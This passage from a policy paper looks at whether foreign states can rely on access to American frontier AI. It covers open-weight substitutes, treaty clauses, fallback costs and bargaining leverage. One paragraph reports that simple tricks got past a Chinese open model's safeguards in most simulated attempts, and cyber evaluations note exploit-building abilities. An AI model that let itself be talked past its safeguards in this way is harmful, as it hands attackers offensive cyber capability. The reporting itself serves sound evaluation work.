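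### Open-weight models as a substitute

The strongest objection to a treaty is that if anyone can download a model nearly as good as the best, countries can use it instead of frontier AI and do not need a promise from Washington. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that suppliers cannot alter or withdraw such a model once users have it.

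On Raschka's measure, the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its score of 337 matched what the best public closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it widens every day until the next open release. The measure leaves out models that developers have built but not released. Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average gap of four months since January.

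Benchmarks with public questions may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on those with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on those with private ones. Developers can train models on public questions, intentionally or not, which may explain part of the difference.

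The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where the best open-weight model is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In October it was six to seven months behind the leading closed models, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. It scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, against 171 for the leaders. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some of these scores rest on only a few tests. The AISI had measured a gap of four to seven months for an earlier GLM model, down from six to ten months in 2025.

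UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint British and American assessment published in July, gives concrete examples of the abilities behind those numbers. It covers Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. The testers gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The strongest closed models built attacks that took full control in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. In a simulated company network where a full attack took 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the full attack in one of ten attempts.

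That comparison overstates what foreign customers lose in a cutoff, because the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, which stay on for ordinary customers. It is also out of date. Bogaart and colleagues report that by November GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

### Hardware and political pressure

A model's weights are of little use without machines to run them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Storing each one in half a byte takes 1.4 terabytes of fast memory, or seven chips with 200 gigabytes each, and users' documents need additional memory. K3.1 Pro is about the same size. It uses only about 104 billion of its parameters to process each token, according to the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026). This speeds up replies, but all the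 parameters still have to be in memory.

A ministry or a large hospital group could own a machine of that kind. Serving a whole country would take a great many, and countries other than the United States and China have together received less than a fifth of the world's new AI computing power. GLM-5.3 is far easier to run. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from DeepLearning.AI, gives its size as 320 billion parameters, so on the same assumptions it would fit on a single chip.

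The best open-weight models are Chinese, and using them carries political risk. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts, while the same tricks failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but the AISI had also found that safeguards on earlier Chinese open models barely hindered its tests. In August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open models with advanced hacking capabilities. The State Department has warned 35 countries about joining Chinese AI initiatives, and a government that runs its hospitals on Kimi, a Chinese model, could face similar pressure over its choice of model.

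Many countries have accepted that risk so far. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen models and that Huawei markets DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America.

Nobody has promised these countries the next model either. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks over security fears, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Moonshot deliberately weakened K3.1 Pro's ability to write attacks before publishing it, according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Either company could keep its next model closed, and Beijing could order it to.

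A country that wants to avoid Chinese models can use an American one, but it would fall further behind. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December, and Raschka puts it 177 days behind the closed leaders, almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its overall score on this index equals that of Fable 5 in June, so less than six months after Washington barred foreigners from Fable 5, anyone in the world could download an American model that matched it.

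### When open-weight models are enough

Whether such a substitute is good enough depends on how fast the best models improve and on what Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy call the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or other cheap alternatives. They sort possible futures into four combinations, according to whether each variable is high or low.

If progress is slow and the newest models have only a small advantage, the objection to a treaty holds. A model three months old would do almost everything the newest one does, and a country would gain more from owning machines than from a promise of access. If progress is slow but the advantage is large, open-weight models would not be enough, and a treaty would be easier to write because it could name a model that stayed current for years.

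Fast progress with a small premium for frontier models favours countries that can keep up. Open models would stay close to the best, but users would have to replace theirs every few months, which takes chips and engineers. Countries without those chips and engineers would still depend on a foreign company to run the model, so they would need guaranteed access to computing power more than to any particular model.

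The Carnegie paper calls the combination of fast progress and a large premium "Chokepoint World". In this scenario, one company or a small group has systems that others cannot copy, and the United States has both the motive and the means to restrict them. User states would most need a guarantee of access in this case, but Washington would be least willing to give one.

Open-weight models might also fall behind faster if access to frontier models were restricted. Leicht cites reports that companies six to nine months behind the leaders, such as DeepSeek, owe part of their success to distillation, which requires wide access to the leaders' models. If developers found a way to stop distillation, open-weight models would become a worse substitute just as the leaders' models became harder to access.

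AI progress is fast at the end of 2026, and the advantage of a frontier model depends on the job. A hospital that uses AI to summarise patients' records could switch to Kimi K3.1 Pro and lose little. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, argues that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open ones in "perpetual catch-up". Falling behind is a serious problem for a bank whose attackers use the newest tools. But Woodward and Rogoyski point out that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software, which a bank can fix without a frontier model.

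The lag in days also does not show how much a country is missing. Kimi's 93-day lag amounted to 31 points on Raschka's index, and the same lag would mean about twice as many points if progress were twice as fast. A user state therefore cannot assume that a substitute that is adequate today will remain so. Washington would give up least by promising access now, while open models are close behind, but user states would need Washington to keep the promise after the gap had widened.

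## What a guarantee for AI could contain, tested on five cases

Since the June 2026 cutoff, researchers, companies and governments have suggested ways to make access to frontier models more secure. Their ideas cover much of what an access guarantee would need, and the older treaties contain most of the rest.

### Who has proposed what

Woodward and Rogoyski want user states to negotiate standing assurances like those governments already use for energy and defence supplies. The home state would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult its partners before acting, exempt allies and provide remedies. Even during a restriction, developers would keep serving allied cybersecurity agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

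Reiners wants Washington to guarantee access because fear of a "kill switch" pushes customers towards other suppliers, though he thinks the European alarm is overblown. He points out that in 2025 the administration relaxed its controls on selling Nvidia chips to China to avoid handing that market to Huawei. Chatham House advises countries that side with one superpower to put access guarantees in a bilateral agreement, along with the conditions for suspending it.

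Other proposals offer the home state something in return. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper from the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace, calls for a binding agreement limited to extreme dangers, such as people losing control of the most advanced systems. He expects most countries to refuse unless the same bargain gives them access. He cites Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a warning and wants the access to be "real, funded, and early". The access he proposes consists of shared regional computing centres, publicly funded open models and help with adapting open models, but it does not include a right to buy closed models such as Claude.

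Anton Leicht, a Carnegie Endowment fellow, suggests that countries trade data-centre sites for access. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that host countries should ask for access "at least at parity with the US commercial market". He thinks a country could probably get such a deal if it could offer a gigawatt of capacity, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, within one to two years. The research group Forethought makes the same proposal and would also ask for comparable access for allied armed forces.

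In April 2025 Microsoft promised that if any government ordered it to suspend cloud services in Europe, it would fight the order in court. It said it would write that commitment into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission. It also planned to store back-up copies of its code in Switzerland, which European partners could use if a court forced Microsoft to suspend services. The plan does not mention the weights of AI models. Directions on Microsoft (2025), a firm of analysts, noted that the promise to litigate works only while the US government obeys its courts.

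China has made its offers mainly to developing countries. On 17 June, as the G7 summit ended, its foreign minister, Wang Yi, invited every country to join a new AI cooperation organisation. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) contrasted Beijing's cheap or free models with the G7's talk of trusted partners. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in July, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Newsday (2026) reported that President Xi Jinping then promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and offered 30 countries a Chinese weather-warning tool. By November the organisation had 38 founding members, and China was the first to approve the agreement, according to *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (EconoTimes, 2026). The ministry's summary mentions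 cooperation, governance and shared benefits, but no right to use any Chinese model.

The US State Department offers partnership without a guarantee. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary who designed Pax Silica, warns in *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* that countries building their own AI will achieve only "synchronized mediocrity". He recalls that the United States had no maker of core 5G equipment, so its companies bought the equipment from allies and built software to run on it. He is right that building separately is wasteful, but the comparison is weak because a 5G antenna keeps working after its maker stops selling, while a remote model stops working when its provider cuts off access. Helberg also defended the June controls as a brief measure to keep infrastructure safe, according to The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026).

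### Who is bound, and for which models

A guarantee has to bind the home state, because the June order came from a government. It also has to bind the supplier, because companies exclude customers, raise prices and retire models on their own initiative. Britain did both in 1904 through Marconi's licence. American AI developers need no such licence, so Congress would have to impose the duty by law, or the developers would have to accept it by contract.

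Leicht prefers contracts with companies because deals with Washington tend to spread into other subjects. In the 80,000 Hours interview he cites the UK-US Technology Prosperity Deal, which stalled after the United States brought food safety standards into the talks in December 2025. But his example also counts against relying on companies, since OpenAI withdrew from part of its planned British data-centre project, citing copyright rules and energy prices. A country therefore needs both a treaty with the government and a contract with the company.

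The promise should cover everyone in the user state's territory, whatever their nationality. It should also state whether it covers foreign-owned firms and resellers, because otherwise the supplier will decide.

The promise should not name a model, because any model it named would soon be out of date. Leicht's parity rule would cover any model on general sale in the home state, so the government would not be promising models it had not yet seen. He argues that if every American firm can use a model without strict checks, the security objection to selling it to allies cannot be very strong.

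Restricted models such as Claude Mythos 5 need a separate route. A foreign bank that met published standards on security and ties to China could get the model on the same terms as an American bank. Leicht's interviewer cited a Wired report that the June order was partly a reaction to Anthropic's giving Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that the administration linked to China. With a published standard, both companies would have known in advance whether SK Telecom qualified. *Trump puts allies on notice* (Ya Libnan, 2026) reports that Anthropic already planned to offer Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, so there would be applicants.

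### Notice, consultation and reasons

The telegraph treaty required no advance notice of a suspension, while the United States promised six years' notice for GPS. A government that has just found a dangerous flaw in a model cannot wait a month, so a realistic clause would treat emergencies separately. For an ordinary restriction, such as a new licensing rule, the home state would consult its partners and give 90 days' notice. In an emergency it could act at once but would have to send written reasons within three days. The emergency restriction would lapse after 14 days unless the home state renewed it and explained why.

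Negotiators could change any of these numbers. The expiry date matters most because the government must act to keep a restriction in place, whereas the 1865 treaty let a suspension continue indefinitely.

The home state should also have to choose the narrowest measure that deals with the danger. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues for intermediate options. Anthropic later restored Fable 5 with a stricter safety classifier, so a duty to consider tighter safeguards first might have kept part of the service running. The clause should also let suppliers continue under the old rules until they have a workable way to meet new conditions. American customs rules lacked that protection in 2025 and stopped much of the mail to the United States.

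### Equal treatment and price

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht compares AI exporters to a software vendor that overcharges, to the oil cartel OPEC when it restricts supply, and to Russia when it cuts supply off. He warns countries against buying expensive independence to solve a minor pricing problem.

His remedy for overcharging is competition, so a country should avoid data centres and software that work with only one developer's models. A treaty could also require 90 days' notice of price rises and national treatment, meaning that foreigners pay no more than the developer's home customers for the same service. It should not apply most-favoured-nation treatment to discounts for poorer countries, and it should list special rates for government agencies as an exception.

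A squeeze on supply is harder to police because, as Leicht notes, exporters can always pretend to have run short. In a real shortage, the supplier should cut every customer's allowance by the same percentage, at home and abroad. To check this, an inspector would need confidential figures on how much computing power each country received. The inspector could also test whether foreigners were getting a weaker model.

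### Grounds for refusal and who reviews them

RUSI asks who sets the tiers of access, on what published criteria, and what recourse excluded users have. It contrasts the American executive order of 2 June with the EU's AI Act. The EU's AI Office can also demand access to a model, but published articles set out its powers, while a classified threshold determines which models the American scheme covers.

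A closed list of grounds for refusal would apply the same principle. A supplier or home state could refuse a customer because of sanctions, evidence of misuse, links to the military intelligence of a named country, or a safety defect in the model, but not because of a dispute over tariffs, digital taxes or food standards. A general exemption for "security", like the one in Ramzanali and Rajan's neutrality bill, would allow almost any refusal.

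The United States would insist on judging its own security needs, and the WTO cases suggest that no tribunal could stop it. A standing panel could still check within days whether the stated ground was on the list, whether the home state had sent its reasons, whether the restriction had expired, and whether American customers had got their service back first. The panel could not restore service, but its findings would determine who paid for the interruption. The Biden administration's 2024 proposal for the WTO similarly provided for compensation but no review of the security decision.

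### A fallback that the home state cannot switch off

The promise user states are most likely to get is the right to keep using older models. Whenever the home state restricted a model, the previous model would stay available for at least a year. Developers would also have to give a year's notice before retiring a model, because customers build software around it.

Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights of open models at home, with enough machines to run them, because a foreign host can cut off access as easily as an API provider can. They note that even this fallback was threatened in July 2026, after reports that Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. The Little Tech Association objected on behalf of 179 founders and companies, and two days later a coalition that included Microsoft and Nvidia publicly defended open models. If Washington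 imposed such restrictions on its allies, it would control their access to both the frontier model and the substitute. A guarantee should therefore include a promise not to penalise a partner for running lawfully obtained open weights.

Hosting a developer's machines does not protect a country from a cutoff. The June letter covered transfers to any destination, so Claude would have gone offline in a Frankfurt data centre too. Lawfare calls the "sovereignty cloud" services that American companies sell abroad "disingenuous". Local machines would help more if the host could take them over. Britain's 1879 cable contract let the government take possession of the stations in an emergency. A data-centre contract could likewise let the host pay rent to run its own fallback model on the chips during a cutoff.

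### Penalties and exit

The 1865 telegraph treaty entitled customers only to a refund of the price of a lost message. For AI, the supplier could automatically pay customers twice the fees for the days they lost access. If it had to pay even when its home state had ordered the cutoff, it would have a reason to lobby against the order. The home state would reimburse the supplier if the panel found that the order broke the treaty.

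The postal union requires one year's notice to leave, which is reasonable but short compared with the life of a data centre. Many investment treaties protect existing investments for ten years or more after the treaty ends, and an AI treaty could protect existing access contracts in the same way.

### The clauses in five cases

**A home-state order like that of June 2026.** Under the guarantee, the order would still have taken effect within hours. But partners would have received written reasons by 15 June, when the G7 leaders met, and the order would have lapsed on 26 June unless Washington renewed it. Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for selected American organisations that day, and foreign organisations that met the same standards could have demanded access too. Customers would have received compensation. Washington would probably have refused to exempt allied territory, for fear that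 foreign spies would use French accounts.

While Fable was still offline, Leicht told 80,000 Hours that the halt did not breach parity, because Americans had lost the model too. That would be true under a contract with Anthropic. A treaty could instead apply the parity test to the government's order, which singled out foreigners.

**A company leaving a country.** Suppose a developer decides that a country's new copyright law makes the market unprofitable and announces it will close all accounts there in a week. A treaty that bound only governments would not apply. The supplier's own duty would give customers a year to move while the older model kept running. The duty would still let the developer leave, because few companies would enter a market they could never quit. Enforcing the notice period would be difficult if the developer had no property in the country, so the contract should require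 a deposit there. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that organisations use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different home states, plus an open-weight model.

**A shortage with rationing.** The guarantee would change this case most. When American enrichment plants ran short of capacity in 1974, all 15 American applicants got firm contracts, but only 33 of 78 foreign requests did. If officials had divided those 48 contracts in proportion to requests, the Americans would have got about eight and the foreigners about 40. A home state would resist the clause because its own customers would lose out, as the Americans would have lost seven contracts here. It might agree more readily to give countries that host data centres first claim on part of the capacity they house.

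**Sanctions or war.** No home state is likely to promise service to a country it is fighting, and Iran's experience with SWIFT and Intelsat suggests that sanctions would also override the guarantee. A sanctioned country could expect at most an exemption that let its hospitals keep using older models. Neutral countries could ask for more. In June 2026, attackers struck large data centres in the Gulf on the grounds that they supported one side's military operations, according to Stauffacher. The outages spread to banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the war. A treaty could require suppliers to move neutral customers' work to other regions with the same priority as everyone else's, if those regions had spare machines. The strikes also show that hosting data centres in exchange for access may make a country a target.

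**A safety halt that applies to everyone.** Suppose a developer discovers that its newest model will help users make a biological weapon, and withdraws it worldwide. The guarantee should allow this and require no more than a refund, because a large penalty would give the developer a reason to keep a dangerous model running. Foreign customers would keep the previous model unless it had the same defect, and would have a right to the new one on the day Americans got it back. This same-day rule would stop a home state from disguising a restriction on foreigners as a general halt.

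### What a cutoff would cost one country

Suppose a rich country of 10 million people spends $400 million a year on foreign AI services, all from one supplier with revenue of $50 billion, and the service stops for 18 days once every five years. Hospitals, banks, utilities and ministries employ 200,000 essential users, who account for a tenth of national use.

Woodward and Rogoyski report that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to run Kimi K3. They estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, or about $40,000 a chip, and uses 130 to 180 megawatts. At those rates, twenty sets of 64 chips would cost about $51 million and use about 1.7 to 2.3 megawatts.

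| Item | Calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centre | 1,280 chips at $40,000, spread over four years | $12.8 million |
| Electricity | 1.5 kilowatts a chip, at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour | $2 million |
| Staff | Assumed | $3 million |
| Total | | About $18 million |

If each set generates 10,000 tokens a second, the 20 sets can serve 10,000 people at once at 20 tokens a second each. That is enough if no more than one essential user in 20 is waiting for a reply at any moment.

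The fallback adds 4.5 per cent to the country's AI bill. It costs $90 million over five years, so it pays for itself if it prevents losses of $5 million a day during the 18-day cutoff. That is $25 a day for each essential user, about an hour's pay in a rich country. A poorer country would pay the same for chips but lose less money for each hour of work lost, so it would do better to share a fallback with its neighbours. A fallback covering all national use would cost about $180 million a year, almost half the price of the normal service.

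The supplier would earn about $20 million from the country in 18 days, so a penalty of twice the fees would be $40 million. If American customers offered 50 per cent more for the same capacity during a shortage, the supplier would gain $10 million by breaking its promise and pay $40 million in penalties. The penalty is therefore large enough to deter a commercial breach, although it is less than a thousandth of the supplier's revenue. The supplier would probably pass on the expected cost of cutoffs. Spreading the $40 million over five years would add $8 million a year, or 2 per cent, to the price.

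The same $40 million would not deter the home state, because the US government spends about $7 trillion a year, or $40 million about every three minutes. Thirty countries of this size would account for $12 billion a year, almost a quarter of the supplier's revenue. If they threatened to leave together, the supplier would have a strong reason to lobby Washington on their behalf.

### Why a home state would sign

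Money is the most obvious reason for the United States to promise access. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that developers earn a growing share of their revenue outside the country, which makes a cutoff bad for business. The June order showed, however, that a government can override that interest. A promise would also help American companies compete with Chinese models that no one can withdraw. But President Donald Trump, quoted by Ya Libnan, said the United States was "leading everybody by a lot", and a government that believes this may see little need to reassure its customers.

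User states could also offer or withhold things the United States needs. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes the incentives that a country acting alone could offer an American or Chinese company, including public data, energy and preferential treatment. It argues that countries would have more control over their future if they coordinated. According to guywj's *The Future's Not Set*, Judith Dada suggested a way to do this in The Economist, with the Netherlands contributing ASML's chipmaking machines, South Korea its memory chips, Japan its semiconductor equipment, and Canada and Norway their energy.

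The chipmaking machines give allies their strongest leverage, but it is hard to use. Forethought proposes that allies threaten to sell the machines to China instead of the United States. Brookings notes that American export rules already cover some equipment made abroad with American technology, so Washington could try to block those sales. The Netherlands could still refuse to supply American customers, but ASML would lose the revenue, and the world, including the Netherlands, would get fewer chips.

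Minerals attract Washington's attention, as Kazakhstan found. It joined Pax Silica in June and then China's organisation, and is the only country known to belong to both (Stanciuc, 2026, *Pax Silica*). The State Department responded by drafting the letter that told 35 countries to choose between the two. A country that uses its minerals to deal with both sides may therefore get a warning rather than a guarantee.

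Sites for data centres are easier to bargain with, because both sides gain. Developers want capacity sooner than they can build it at home. Leicht, quoted by 80,000 Hours, estimates that a big data centre realistically takes 18 to 24 months to build. A host that takes four years has little to offer. Timing also matters. The United Arab Emirates had to work hard just to get American chips, so it could not ask for much more. Woodward and Rogoyski add that it accepted limits on its cooperation with China.

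User states would bargain better if they could credibly do without American models. Leicht estimates that a group of allies could build its own frontier model for about $500 billion over four years. The richest democracies could afford that together, but he doubts that any treasury would pay its share without a clear way to earn the money back. A cheaper project that stayed four months behind and published its weights might worry Washington more, since it would undercut American sales. It would also depend on learning from the American models it was meant to replace.

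### How easily a president could end it

A formal treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the US Senate, but the president can probably withdraw from one without Congress. When President Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. In 1979 the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding whether Carter had the power to end the treaty. In 2018 the Trump administration gave notice that the United States would leave the postal union, also without a vote in Congress. An agreement the president makes alone would be weaker still, because the next president could drop it as easily as Trump dropped the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018.

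Congress can also override a treaty by passing a later law, as it did to the Tarapur fuel agreement in 1978. American courts enforce many treaties only after Congress has put them into domestic law. A hospital in Lyon that sued in Washington would need such a law as well as the treaty.

Congress could make the promise more durable. In 2023 it barred the president from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, and it could give an AI treaty the same protection. It could also write the notice periods and expiry dates into the export control act. The Commerce Department would then have to follow them even if the president left the treaty, and American customers could sue if it did not. But this would require members of Congress to restrict their government's control over its most valuable technology, mostly to benefit people who cannot vote for them.
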